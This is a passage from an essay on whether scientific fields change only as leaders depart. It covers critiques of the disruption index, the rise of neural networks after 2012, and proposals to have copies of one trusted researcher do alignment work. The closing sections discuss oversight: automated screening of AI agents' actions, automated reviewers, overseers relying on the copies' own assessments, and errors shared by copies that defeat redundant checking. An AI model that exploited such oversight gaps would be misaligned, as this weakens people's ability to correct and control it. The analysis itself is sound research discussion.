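Two more mechanical problems also make older papers look more disruptive than recent ones. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) points out that reference lists have grown several times longer over the past half century. The longer a paper's list, the more likely a later author is to cite something on it, which lowers the paper's score. And if a database has no record of a paper's references, no later paper can be counted as citing them, so the paper gets a perfect 1. Since scientists' early papers are older than their late ones, their work would seem to become less disruptive over their careers even if the scientists hadn't changed. Ranking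 papers only against others from the same year removes most of this distortion.

It doesn't remove the effect of a scientist's own earlier work. If a biologist publishes a method at 30 and a much better version at 55, many users of the new version will cite both papers, so the second gets a low score even if it has completely replaced the first. This can't lower the score of a scientist's first paper, but it affects nearly all of a successful scientist's later ones. In Chemistry World's *Scientists produce more novel but less disruptive work as they age*, Wu says that older researchers disrupt less because they are building on their existing work. If so, the falling index may mostly reflect scientists continuing their earlier work. That could make a field rigid, but it is much milder than fighting new ideas.

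### Iraq, Nigeria and the limits of the index

The *Science* study also reports that countries with younger scientists, such as China and India, produce more disruptive work than the United States and Britain. Larrègue and Gingras redrew the graph from the study's data for 2010 and labelled the countries at the top. The most disruptive were Iraq, where 57.5 per cent of papers had a positive score, and Nigeria, with 56 per cent. India came 26th with 34.3 per cent and China 66th with 26.9.

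Age can't explain the gap between these countries. The average academic age was almost the same in Iraq (5.2 years), Nigeria (5.5) and China (5.4), yet Iraq's share of disruptive papers was about thirty percentage points higher than China's. High disruption scores were more common in small research systems. The ten most disruptive countries had 2,608 authors on average, and the ten least disruptive had 40,348.

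Larrègue and Gingras suggest that authors in such places may cite national work instead of the usual international references, or that the index reflects other habits unrelated to ideas. The database may also contribute, because it omits references to anything it doesn't hold, and it probably holds fewer Nigerian journals than American ones. A paper missing half its references will look more disruptive for the reasons given above.

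This is strong evidence against using the index to rank countries. It is weaker evidence against the career result, because a scientist who spends forty years in one country faces much the same national habits throughout. The index could therefore pick up a real change in one person's work even if it is useless for comparing Nigeria with China. But that would still need to be shown, and the effect of a scientist's own earlier papers is a good reason to doubt it.

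### American and British references after 1994

To estimate the effect of retirement, the team used a form of difference-in-differences, comparing the age of references in American and British papers before and after 1994. It concluded that the end of compulsory retirement "*caused* a sustained shift toward citing older literature". Britain is a sensible control for these years because it kept its own default retirement rule until 2011. But it is only one country, and anything else that happened in either country in the 1990s could affect the result.

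The estimates are small and give little evidence of a sustained shift. Larrègue and Gingras note that the difference was statistically significant only in 1998 and 1999, when American references were about 0.3 years (a little under four months) older than expected from the comparison with Britain.

They then extended the comparison beyond the ten or so years in the original graph. References have been getting older for about a century, in both countries since well before 1994, and the American figures did not jump afterwards. In the *Science* team's own data, the two countries began to diverge around 1989, five years too early for the end of compulsory retirement to be the cause. In the Web of Science, another large citation database, the average reference between 1995 and 2024 was 10 years old in the United States and 9.9 in Britain.

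The drift from 1989 is the most serious of these problems. If the two countries were already diverging before the change, the gap in 1998 may have nothing to do with retirement. A rise shared by both countries is no objection, since the method uses only the gap between them. The Web of Science averages can't rule out a small gap in the late 1990s, because they include many years after Britain had dropped its own rule.

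Four months also seems too large an effect for the number of people involved. By the team's figure of one month per year of career, a professor forty years into a career cites work about 3.3 years older than a newcomer does. Such professors would have to write about 9 per cent of all papers in place of newcomers to raise the national average age of references by 0.3 years. Toldi and Harris report in *When Should Scientists Retire?* that the share of British academic staff over 66 rose from 1.9 to 3.4 per cent in the years after 2011. A similar rise in the United States would make references about eighteen days older on average. Older professors also influence the references of students and of authors whose papers they review, but that influence would have to be several times larger than the direct effect to explain the rest.

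Larrègue and Gingras add that France, Germany and Switzerland still make professors retire, and that none of them scores higher on the disruption index than the United States. This adds little to their case, because they have just shown that the index can't be used to compare countries.

Even a convincing effect on references would not establish Planck's principle, because the comparison doesn't measure whether American fields abandoned fewer false beliefs after 1994 or whether fewer outsiders entered fields whose leaders stayed. It doesn't rule out these effects either. The rule change kept a small number of people in their jobs for a few extra years, and many of them may no longer have dominated their fields, so the comparison could easily have missed the harm done by a few powerful leaders. Britain's change in 2011 offers a second test, with the roles of the two countries reversed. If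 retirement rules matter, the gap in references should have narrowed afterwards. Oxford and Cambridge later introduced their own retirement rules, which would also allow a comparison within Britain.

### Other measures give a different picture

Evans has also coauthored work that undermines the simple story about age. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (Fang and Evans, 2025) sorts citations by what else the citing author cites. A citation is foundational if the author also cites more papers that built on the cited work than papers that came before it, and extensional if the reverse is true. If the author cites neither, the citation is called generalizing, because the author has usually picked up a result or tool without its surrounding literature.

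The disruption index mixes foundational citations with generalizing ones. It gives high scores both to the paper that introduced CRISPR gene editing, which opened a field, and to a paper describing ImageJ, a program for analysing scientific images. Biologists who use ImageJ cite it alone because they have no reason to discuss earlier image software. About 74 per cent of the citations that the index treats as disruptive are generalizing. The share of foundational citations also identifies papers that won Nobel Prizes better than the index does.

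Fang and Evans returned to the question of age and found that older scientists' papers were slightly more foundational and much less generalizing. On this reading, as scientists age, they produce less work that people in other fields can use without knowing the field it came from, but they start new lines of research no less often. The positive link between age and foundational work is weak and the study doesn't establish causes, so it doesn't show that age makes scientists better at opening fields. But the finding does mean that the headline result of the *Science* study depends on which citations one counts.

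Wang Fang (2026), in *资深科学家的颠覆性成果“更长久”*, reports for *China Science Daily* on an October 2026 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that followed about 206,000 scientists with careers of more than forty years. Highly disruptive papers again became rarer with age, but papers that displaced earlier work and were not themselves displaced rose from about 1 per cent of output at the start of a career to 2.2 per cent after forty years.

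Lasting influence doesn't necessarily count in favour of older scientists, because a wrong idea that replaces earlier ones and that nobody dares to challenge would also be persistently disruptive by this definition. The researchers themselves suggest that senior scientists' papers may last because senior scientists get more citations, press coverage and funding. Balazs Aczel of Eötvös Loránd University raises another difficulty, which applies to every study of this kind. A young scientist with a bold idea may invite a senior colleague to be a co-author, and a list of authors doesn't show whose idea it was.

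### Age or staying in one place

Most scientists who have worked for forty years have also spent much of that time in the same field, so age and specialization are hard to separate. Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026), in *The Longevity of Innovation*, tried to do this by measuring how readily scientists move. They model the number of fields F in which someone has published after N papers as

F ∝ N^β.

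The higher a scientist's β, the longer they keep entering new fields. Herbert Simon, who worked in economics, psychology and computer science, had a β of 0.72, so every time he doubled his number of papers, his number of fields grew by about 65 per cent (2^0.72 = 1.65). Giovanni Abbiendi, a physicist, had a β of 0.23, so his number of fields grew by about 17 per cent with each doubling.

They then compared 87,419 scientists with careers of at least forty years. The quarter with the highest β, whom they call generalists, were more likely at every career stage to write papers in the top 5 per cent for disruption than the specialists at the other end. Generalists near the end of their careers did about as well as specialists near the beginning. Generalists also relied less on literature from their student years, but they published fewer papers each year and have become rarer over the past century.

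Disruption fell with career age in every group, including generalists, although the rate of decline varied a lot. So changing fields doesn't seem to cancel the effect of a long career, at least as the index measures it. The abstract's statement that specialists "exhibit the age-related decline in innovation" could wrongly suggest that generalists escape it.

The index may also favour generalists simply because someone new to a field has no earlier papers there for others to cite alongside the latest one. The gap was also present early in careers, before most people had time to move far, so part of it probably reflects what kind of person becomes a generalist. Lin and her coauthors also found that scientists resemble their advisers in how much they move, which could mean that restlessness is partly learned or that restless students choose restless advisers.

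Lin and her colleagues think generalists benefit from repeatedly being newcomers, which loosens people's attachment to what they learned first. Knowing more fields doesn't seem to explain the benefit, because papers that cited a wider range of fields were less disruptive, and teams of generalists did better than teams of specialists even when their references covered equally many fields. The newcomer explanation fits a finding by Cui and colleagues in the earlier version of the *Science* study that scientists who changed topics, moved to another institution or worked with younger coauthors cited newer literature than those who didn't. That finding matters because it doesn't use the disruption index, but it is still only a correlation, since people who like new ideas may be the ones who move.

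Staying in one place seems a likelier cause of rigidity than age. Scientists of the same career age differ a good deal depending on how much they move, and older scientists look no worse at founding new lines of research if we don't count software and tools as disruption. The earliest converts to plate tectonics were unusually senior, and outsiders entered fields mainly after the deaths of younger stars.

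The case isn't proven, because nobody has assigned scientists to new fields at random. A better test would follow scientists who had to change fields because of events outside their control, such as an institute closing, and compare them with similar colleagues who stayed. The steady ageing of references also shows that long careers affect even scientists who change fields. But a leader's years in office are probably a poor guide to the risk of an entrenched mistake. The time the leader has spent working on the same problem with the same assumptions would be a more useful measure.

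## How neural networks took over artificial intelligence

In the 2010s, researchers in artificial intelligence replaced many of their established methods with neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units. This change depended little on scientists dying. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, the best-known critics of neural networks, both lived until 2016. In 2012 a neural network won a public contest by a wide margin, which probably sped up the change. Faster hardware, more money and many newcomers also helped, and the available studies can't fully separate these causes.

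### From the perceptron to the 2012 contest

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, an early neural network, in the late 1950s. The simplest kind, which has one layer, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert pointed out that a single-layer perceptron can't compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on.

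The proof uses w₁ and w₂ for the weights and t for the threshold. The machine must output yes when only one input is on, so w₁ > t and w₂ > t. It must output no when both are off, so t ≥ 0. Then w₁ + w₂ > 2t ≥ t, so the machine wrongly outputs yes when both inputs are on.

A second layer removes this limit, but many researchers thought the criticism applied to neural networks in general. In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, Olazaran (1996) argues that this reading became the official history because symbolic AI, the rival approach of programming computers to reason with explicit symbols, was becoming an established and legitimate field. In The Scientist's *Of Great God Cybernetics And His Fair-Haired Child*, Papert insists that he and Minsky only wanted to clarify what neural networks could do.

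Three years after the book, Stephen Grossberg published networks that model the exclusive-or function, according to *Neural Networks Regularization Through Representation Learning* (2018). That met the narrow objection, but most researchers stayed away until the 1980s, when better ways to train multilayer networks, and computers able to simulate them, revived interest. The field kept some official support in the meantime. Stanford HAI's *From Brain to Machine* reports that in the late 1970s and early 1980s two US agencies funded Jay McClelland, David Rumelhart and Geoffrey Hinton, who became leaders of the revival.

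The revival of neural networks doesn't fit Planck's principle, because their main critics lived to see it. Rosenblatt, their main advocate, had died in 1971. His critics, Minsky and Papert, reissued their book *Perceptrons* in 1987 with a handwritten dedication to him. Papert conceded to *The Scientist* that neural networks had become the new favourite, but he was describing their popularity, which doesn't mean he had changed his mind.

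Neural networks still had a poor reputation in the 2000s, when many researchers thought that deep ones, with many layers, needed too much computing to be practical. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a deep network, now called AlexNet, in ImageNet, an annual contest in which programs had to identify the objects in photographs. Each program could make five guesses per picture. AlexNet's guesses all missed the right answer for about 15 per cent of pictures, compared with 26 per cent for the runner-up.

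### Who joined before it was respectable

*The Role of Students in Pioneering New Fields of Science and Technology* (Rappa and Debackere, 1991) reports a 1990 survey of people who had recently published on neural networks, 720 of whom replied. Rappa and Debackere called the earliest quarter to enter the field "pioneers" because they had started before most of their peers thought the subject significant or even legitimate.

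Among the 377 academics in the main comparison, nearly 70 per cent of the pioneers were students when they started, compared with about 54 per cent of later entrants. Pioneers who started as students were 24 on average, and those who already had their degrees were 34. Combining the two groups gives an average of about 27 for pioneers, and the same calculation gives about 31 for later entrants. So the pioneers were only about four years younger on average, and almost a third of them already had their degrees.

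Rappa and Debackere suggest that students can take risks because they have no reputation to lose and don't yet need grants. Messeri's explanation of plate tectonics predicts the reverse, that senior scientists with secure jobs should move first. The survey suggests that younger researchers moved first, but it reached only people who were still publishing on neural networks in 1988 or 1989, so it may have missed older pioneers from the 1960s who had retired. Retirement alone could explain the gap only if nearly half of the pioneers who started after their degrees were missing, even assuming that none of the student pioneers were. That seems like a lot, though some pioneers may also be missing because they gave up on the field.

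Pioneers and later entrants differed more clearly in their motives. Pioneers said they cared more about the intellectual appeal of neural networks and less about funding, recognition, other people's successes and the opinions of leading researchers. They also planned to stay for more than ten years, while later entrants planned on two to five. Whether someone had started as a student made little difference to these answers. The survey probably exaggerates how high-minded early entrants were, because people were recalling decisions made years earlier and the pioneers who cared most about funding may have been the first to leave.

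The pioneers also reported about as much encouragement from supervisors and colleagues as later entrants did. This doesn't fit the idea that the pioneers were young researchers defying their elders, though students whose supervisors discouraged them may never have entered the field.

Wray (2004), in *An examination of the contributions of young scientists in new fields*, found that middle-aged scientists made a disproportionate share of the significant discoveries in the first 22 years of bacteriology. He argues that a discoverer needs resources that only people near the centre of a research community can get. The two studies are compatible if young people are more willing to join an unproven field but need time, or well-placed colleagues, to achieve much in it.

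### What established researchers did after 2012

If time spent on the same problem matters more than age, the researchers who stuck most closely to their earlier work should have fared worst when deep learning (the use of many-layered neural networks) took over. Bao, Lu and Li (2026), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, tested this on 5,359 researchers who published between 2003 and 2012 at NeurIPS or ICML, the two leading machine-learning conferences. They tracked these researchers' papers at both conferences until 2022.

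The persistence score runs from 0 to 100. A language model represents the meaning of each paper's title and abstract as a list of numbers, which are used to compare papers. The score is the average similarity between a researcher's papers from one year and 1,000 random selections of their earlier papers. Someone who starts using deep learning on an old problem therefore counts as having moved. The average score was 41, but about half the researchers had no score because it requires papers in at least two different years.

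After 2012, researchers published 0.28 more papers a year for every ten points of persistence, but their papers ranked 1.8 percentile points lower in citations among papers from the same conference and year. This citation gap was close to zero until 2015 and had grown to 2.8 points by 2022. About a fifth of the gap came from persistent researchers working on topics that were losing popularity.

Researchers on the losing side of the shift to neural networks suffered only a small citation penalty. When Bao and colleagues paired 926 persistent researchers with similar but more flexible ones, the difference in citations was about one percentile point and not statistically significant. Persistent researchers come out ahead if we multiply each researcher's number of papers by their citation rank. But persistence isn't the same as resistance to deep learning, since someone who had studied neural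 networks since the 1990s and carried on would also score high on persistence.

Drawing on earlier research, Bao and colleagues argue that an incumbent's position and influence often matter more than age alone. Their own data only partly support this. Researchers stayed closer to their earlier work when they worked in long-standing teams and after productive years, by about three points for each extra paper. But their previous citation rank hardly mattered, since going from the bottom to the top would add only 1.5 points.

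The model behind these figures compares each researcher with themselves in other years, so it can't show whether eminent people changed less than obscure ones. It also combines the years before and after 2012 and leaves out age, so it can't show that position matters more than age. In a separate analysis, Bao and colleagues found no strong evidence that older researchers became less productive or less cited. Together these results suggest that people of any age are slow to leave a productive routine.

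The researchers who stopped publishing at the two conferences tended to be junior, less productive and less cited. Those whose earlier productivity was one standard deviation higher had less than half the odds of leaving. The turnover therefore mostly removed people with too little influence to have held deep learning back.

The conferences adapted too. NeurIPS, the leading venue, had accepted the AlexNet paper in 2012. In 2013 Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others founded ICLR, a conference devoted to deep learning, and over the following decade the topics at NeurIPS and ICML grew steadily closer to those at ICLR. Bao and colleagues can't tell how much of this shift came from reviewers changing their standards and how much from authors changing what they submitted. They suggest that a change of method can open a field to lower-status people much as a star's death does, because it devalues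 the expertise that gave the incumbents their advantage.

### How much did the contest matter?

Outsiders who entered a field of biology after its star scientist died still depended on reviewers to judge their work. In the ImageNet contest, the organisers counted each program's errors on the same set of pictures, so a researcher's fame couldn't improve the score. Many research areas, including most of alignment research, have no comparable test.

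There is some direct evidence that the result changed people's minds. *The De-democratization of AI* (2020) reports that it surprised many academics and industry experts, and that the contest's organiser called it an "unexpected outcome". LeCun, Bengio and Hinton later called the result the catalyst for deep learning, although Hinton was one of the winners and all three stood to benefit from that account.

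The timing in computer vision also fits. *Citations Are Late* (Ustyuzhanin, Trofimova and Zuenko, 2026) used language models to read paper abstracts and record which methods each paper relied on or disputed. Hand-crafted features, which are rules people write to detect edges, textures and the like, fell from 45 per cent of vision papers in 2010 to 1 per cent in 2019. Deep networks rose from nothing to about 79 per cent. Papers began to dispute the old approach, or report its limits, only around the time of the breakthrough.

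Other specialists had started to switch earlier. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla et al., 2022) puts the move to deep learning between 2009 and 2012. By then researchers were training large models on graphics processors (chips designed for video games), and speech recognition researchers were adopting neural networks. AlexNet may therefore have persuaded the wider field of something a growing minority already believed.

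The ImageNet contest also favoured deep learning, because it supplied an enormous collection of labelled pictures. Dotan and Milli (2019) point out in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* that some methods do best with little data and others with a lot, so the choice of test can decide the winner. They argue that deep learning's success then led researchers to judge all methods in settings with plenty of data and computing, where deep learning was strongest. Someone who cared more about small datasets, or about understanding how a program reaches its answers, could accept the 2012 score and still reasonably prefer another method.

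This is a good reason not to treat the contest as proof that deep learning was better in every way, but the result wasn't arbitrary. AlexNet recognised objects in photographs much better than its rivals, and the whole field wanted to solve that problem. A public test can settle which method performs best at a particular task, but people still have to decide whether the task matters.

### Hardware, money and newcomers

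The main ideas behind deep learning were decades old by 2012. *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (2025) credits its success mainly to running old algorithms on far more data, which graphics processors made practical. If so, the long delay after 1969 resembles the delay over continental drift. Minsky and Papert's criticism probably drove researchers and funding away from the field, but even enthusiasts couldn't have produced a result like AlexNet's on 1975 computers.

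Spending also rose after the result. Dotan and Milli cite an OpenAI estimate that the computing used for landmark AI results had doubled about every two years before 2012 and every 3.4 months afterwards. The statistician David Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, thinks that other methods might have improved just as much with equal resources and rewards. He notes that public challenges had already driven similar progress for decades in areas such as fingerprint and face recognition, with methods unrelated to deep learning. Nobody can rerun the 2010s with the money spent on other methods, but his point suggests that regularly holding open contests matters more than any one winning method.

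Growth can also change a field's majority view without anyone leaving or changing their mind. If a field of 1,000 people gains 4,000 newcomers who all prefer a new method, that method has 80 per cent support even if all the original members still reject it. Rappa and Debackere estimate that neural-network research grew from a few hundred people to several thousand by the end of the 1980s, so newcomers soon far outnumbered the pioneers. Nearly half of the later academic entrants had already finished their degrees, and these had about nine years' professional experience on average. Many established scientists therefore moved into neural networks, though they may have come from physics or biology and never held a view about symbolic AI.

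Growth alone is unlikely to explain the whole change in computer vision. If careers last 35 years, about a quarter of the field would have left between 2010 and 2019. If everyone else who used hand-crafted features had kept publishing with them at the same rate, the number of vision papers would have had to grow more than thirtyfold to reduce their share to 1 per cent. Some of these people must have switched methods or stopped publishing. Neither Bao and colleagues nor Ustyuzhanin and colleagues tracked known opponents of neural networks, so we can't say how many changed their minds.

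Newcomers don't necessarily make a field's beliefs more accurate. In the 1990 survey, people who joined neural-network research after it became respectable gave more weight than the pioneers did to the opinions of leading researchers and to other people's successes. Newcomers like these will spread a good method quickly if the test behind those successes is fair, but they would probably spread a bad one just as fast if the test were misleading.

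## Copying one trusted researcher: what is proposed and what would change

The field that took up neural networks had thousands of members, who could join, leave or disagree with one another. Under some alignment proposals, copies of a few people, or even of one, would do the research instead. No leading AI company seems to do research this way. Language models still imitate individuals poorly, and companies use copies of general-purpose models.

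If good imitations existed, copying one researcher would probably strengthen most of the conditions that seem to keep outsiders away from a star's field. It would also let developers correct the copies in ways nobody can correct a human star. Much of this comparison is analogy, because the studies of scientists' deaths observed only people.

### A person who can consult copies of themselves

In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described an imaginary machine that answers any question exactly as a person called Hugh would. The imitated Hugh can also use the machine, so he can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano called this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". He thought it was the best available way to define someone's "enlightened judgment" precisely.

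Suppose someone asks Hugh whether a new AI system is safe to release. He might split the question into ten smaller ones and give each to a copy of himself, and each copy might do the same. After three rounds of splitting, there are 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 Hughs. Each does a small task, but together they could handle a problem too large for one person. A copy's job ends when it has answered its question, so HCH has no permanent leader in the usual sense. But at every level, how to divide a question and which answers to trust still depend on Hugh's judgement.

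A version that someone could build would replace the perfect imitation with an AI system's prediction of what Hugh would say after consulting that same system. In another version, developers would train the system to give the answers Hugh rates most highly, which is not strictly imitation. Christiano didn't know whether such versions would be as capable as the underlying AI, or whether they would keep reflecting Hugh's judgement. He saw a tension between these aims, since a more guarded Hugh would make the system less capable but more likely to serve Hugh's interests.

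The main attraction of imitation is safety. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that even advanced systems trained to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction, and answer six counterarguments. Even if they are right, such a system can still repeat a researcher's mistakes.

Imitation also limits what a system can learn. AlphaZero mastered Go without imitating anyone, whereas a system that learned only by imitation would have nothing to copy if nobody had ever played the game. Developers who want a copied researcher to make new discoveries may therefore add other kinds of training, which could make it a better researcher but a less faithful copy.

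### From human-like reasoning to named researchers

*Cognitive Emulation*, published by the AI company Conjecture in February 2023, proposes copying human reasoning in general, not simulating brains or imitating any named person. Conjecture wanted AI systems to succeed at tasks such as chess by the same kind of reasoning that people use, and to keep their abilities within human limits. It expected to leave out most emotions, values and desires. It hoped that such systems could greatly speed up alignment research. It gave few technical details because it feared helping companies racing to build more powerful AI. Conjecture's later page on cognitive emulation describes building AI from components trained for specific tasks, which is even further from copying a person.

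Conjecture suggested as a test that one should be able to replace the people in any safety plan with emulations without changing the results much. A scientific field would probably pass if each scientist were replaced with an emulation of that scientist. If all of them were replaced with emulations of the same scientist, each member might still behave like a competent human, but the differences between members would be gone. One reader of the proposal doubted that human institutions are a safe model to copy, since we don't seem to know how to build companies whose leaders behave well.

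*Project “MIRI as a Service”*, a forum post, comes closest to proposing copies of trusted researchers. Its ideal is to upload the minds of researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, and run thousands of fast copies. Nobody can do this yet, so the post suggests that, as a substitute, developers collect everything a researcher has written, train the best available language model further on it, and rebuild the replica whenever a better model comes out. Copying several people would preserve some disagreement, though colleagues at one institute are likely to share many assumptions.

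A researcher's writings leave out a lot of what they think. Messeri could identify only the year when geologists committed themselves in print, and some may have changed their minds earlier. An imitation trained on published work would miss doubts that the researcher kept private.

Copying a researcher could also preserve a view that the researcher was about to give up. A replica of Planck built from his publications up to 1896 would have learned from someone who thought the law of increasing entropy had no exceptions. In 1900, Planck adopted Boltzmann's statistical view. A replica that weighed evidence as Planck did might have made the same change, but one that had learned only his conclusions would have kept defending the old view.

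### How well models imitate one person

Researchers call an AI imitation of a particular person a digital twin, and they usually test it by putting the same questions to the twin and the person. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) built twins by giving a language model all of a person's data from the Twin-2K-500 survey dataset. These twins were modestly more accurate than the same model with no information about the person, but not significantly more accurate than twins built from demographic facts alone. The full data did improve the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's, though it was still modest. Much of a twin's accuracy seems to come from the person's demographics, and little from the rest of the data.

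A poor twin can still have a low average error. Suppose five people answer a question on a scale of 1 to 5, and their answers are 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4. A model that predicts 3 for everyone is off by only 0.4 points on average, but its predictions don't show how the five people differ.

*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), a November test using personality questionnaires, found this problem in real models. Many stayed close to the population average or to their own defaults, even when their average error was low. The test also covered people with unusually high or low scores, and models that had been given the person's true personality profile. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, though a limited one. Since GPT-4 dates from 2023, newer models might do better than these results suggest.

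A pull towards the average would be especially harmful here. People presumably trust a researcher because that researcher's judgement is better than most, and an imitation that drifted towards typical answers would lose that advantage.

How closely a twin must match the person also depends on its purpose. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) aims for twins whose behaviour could have come from a similar person, which may be good enough for market research. A laboratory that relies on Hugh's judgement needs a twin that makes the judgements Hugh himself would make. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compared twins with people on word associations and on tasks designed to reveal biases. None of these tests covers judgement about research. A well-known researcher also leaves far more text to learn from than a survey respondent does, so a twin of one might be better than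 the survey results suggest.

A reader of the MIRI proposal suggested a more relevant test, in which the imitation and the researcher answer the same questions and the researcher rates how good a substitute the imitation is. This would measure how faithful the imitation is, but not whether its answers are correct. If the researcher is wrong about something important, a faithful copy will give the same wrong answer, and the researcher will rate it highly.

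### General models do the research today

The AI company Anthropic estimates that its Claude models led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from about 1 per cent early in the year. According to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report, AI worked with people on more than 90 per cent of the company's research, but none of the work measured was fully autonomous. About 30,000 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps, were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time.

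OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division of labour. By September the company had what it calls an automated research intern, which could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. But people still set the priorities, and agents did very little high-level planning. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

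Anthropic has also had copies of one model do alignment research. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The weak model stands in for people who have to supervise an AI system more capable than they are. The usual measure of success is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

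(strong model with weak supervision − weak model) / (strong model with correct answers − weak model).

If the three scores are 65, 60 and 80 per cent, the method has recovered a quarter of the gap: (65 − 60) / (80 − 60). The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that two human researchers recovered 23 per cent of the gap in a week. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the agents outperformed human researchers. The nine copies could share findings on a forum, but Anthropic gave them different prompts so that they wouldn't all pursue nearly the same idea.

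None of the nine imitated a person, and the companies have little reason to want an imitation if they hope to improve on their researchers' choices. In another experiment, Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. The Next Web reports that Claude matched the human's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* sets the goal as an AI system that does alignment research as well as top human experts, and such a system needn't resemble any of them.

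The question about copying still applies, because thousands of copies of Claude also share one set of learned habits, although it is harder to say whose habits they are.

### What copying does to each condition

The table lists the conditions from the death studies and what would happen to each if copies of one researcher did most of a field's work. The last column shows which conclusions follow from the definition of a copy and which we can only infer by comparing copies with people.

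| Condition | Evidence from human fields | Effect of copying | Basis for the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eminence that deters outsiders | Moderate | Probably strengthens it | Analogy |
| Large share of the field's output | Suggestive | Strengthens it | Arithmetic for the share, analogy for the deterrence |
| Seats on review and funding bodies | Stars rarely held them | Could create it | Automated review exists, but using copies for it is a guess |
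| Loyal collaborators | Suggestive | Strengthens it | Follows from shared judgement |
| Departure | Fairly good evidence that outsiders enter afterwards | Removes it, unless someone switches the copies off | Follows from the definition |

An outsider who disagreed with a copied researcher would have to compete with many copies of that researcher. *An attempt to steelman OpenAI's alignment plan* lists the advantages of a digital researcher, which can copy itself quickly and doesn't tire or age. If a newcomer published a promising idea, a thousand copies could be working on it the next day. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that outsiders avoid stars partly because they fear being outcompeted, and copying would justify that fear.

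Prestige may matter less than funding. The death studies found only a small effect for the most decorated scientists, and the clearest gap was between well-funded stars and the rest. In AI research, the closest equivalent to a grant is computing power. In a sample week in July, about 6 per cent of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work. For research carried out by AI itself, the share was 12 per cent. If copies of one researcher used most of the safety computing power, rival approaches would have little left, however open-minded the researcher was.

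Copying could also make it easier for newcomers to enter a field. A human star can advise only a few people, and colleagues publish less after losing that advice. If a company sold access to its copies, newcomers could hire the same expert help as everyone else, but that help would come from the researcher whose views they wanted to challenge.

Copies of one researcher could account for a far larger share of a field's output than any star in the death studies. The average star had written about 15 per cent of the papers in the field. If all of OpenAI's agent time came from copies of one person, those copies would account for 3.1 / 4.1, or about three quarters, of the hours worked. Agent hours aren't equivalent to human hours, and the studies don't show how outsiders respond to a share that large.

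Copies could differ most from stars in their formal control. Few stars had recently sat on an NIH panel, and one person has time for only so many meetings, a limit that copies don't have. Anthropic screens every action its agents propose before they carry it out. In August it made more than a billion of these decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 actions. People couldn't make a billion decisions in a month, so software must do nearly all of the screening.

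That screening covers what agents may do, not the quality of their ideas. But Anthropic's automated researchers already need an automated reviewer's approval to run a method. If copies of the lead researcher did the reviewing, that researcher's opinion would decide which experiments anyone ran. The death studies can't show how much harm this would do, because they found hardly any star scientists with that kind of power.

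A star's collaborators may protect the star's ideas out of gratitude or because they believe them. Copies of a researcher would believe the original's ideas, at least at first, because they would start with the same views. Si and Wang's results suggest that a coauthor from a distant subject supplies skills that are hard to replace, but a copy would bring no skill that the original lacks.

Copying would change departure the most. Human stars eventually die, but copies could keep working until someone decided to switch them off. The people making that decision might depend on the copies' own assessments of whether the research was going well. Even if they switched the copies off, they would need other researchers to take over. The outsiders who entered fields after human stars died mostly had careers elsewhere in science, and there would be fewer such people if copies were also doing most of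 the work in neighbouring fields.

Another weakness of all these comparisons is that the human evidence comes from the US life sciences, where anyone can publish in a star's field, while much AI research happens inside companies. Outsiders can't join a company's internal project without its permission, and may not be able to examine the results. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had unusually broad access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's main conclusion that capabilities are advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3). Readers have to take much of the support for this on trust, whereas the scientists who exposed Anversa's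 errors could repeat his experiments in their own laboratories.

### Errors that copies share

Having more copies check a result helps only with mistakes that they don't all make. Suppose that each copy has a 20 per cent chance of missing a particular danger. If the misses are independent, the chance that five copies all miss it is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. Now suppose that half of each copy's misses come from a false belief that all the copies share. If s is the chance that the shared belief hides the danger, and q is the chance that a copy misses it for some other reason, the chance that n copies all miss it is

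s + (1 − s) × qⁿ.

With s = 0.1 and q = 0.11, each copy still misses the danger about 20 per cent of the time, but the chance that all five miss it is about 10 per cent, roughly 300 times as high as before. Adding more copies can't bring that chance below 10 per cent. These numbers are invented. To use the formula for a real group of copies, we would need to know s, which is hard to measure when no one yet knows which beliefs are false.

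Some evidence suggests that imitations of different people resemble one another when they are built on one model. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* found that digital twins' answers vary less than those of the people they imitate. If a laboratory imitated ten researchers to avoid one person's blind spots, the imitations would probably agree with one another more than the ten people do. The finding comes from survey answers, so applying it to research is again an analogy.

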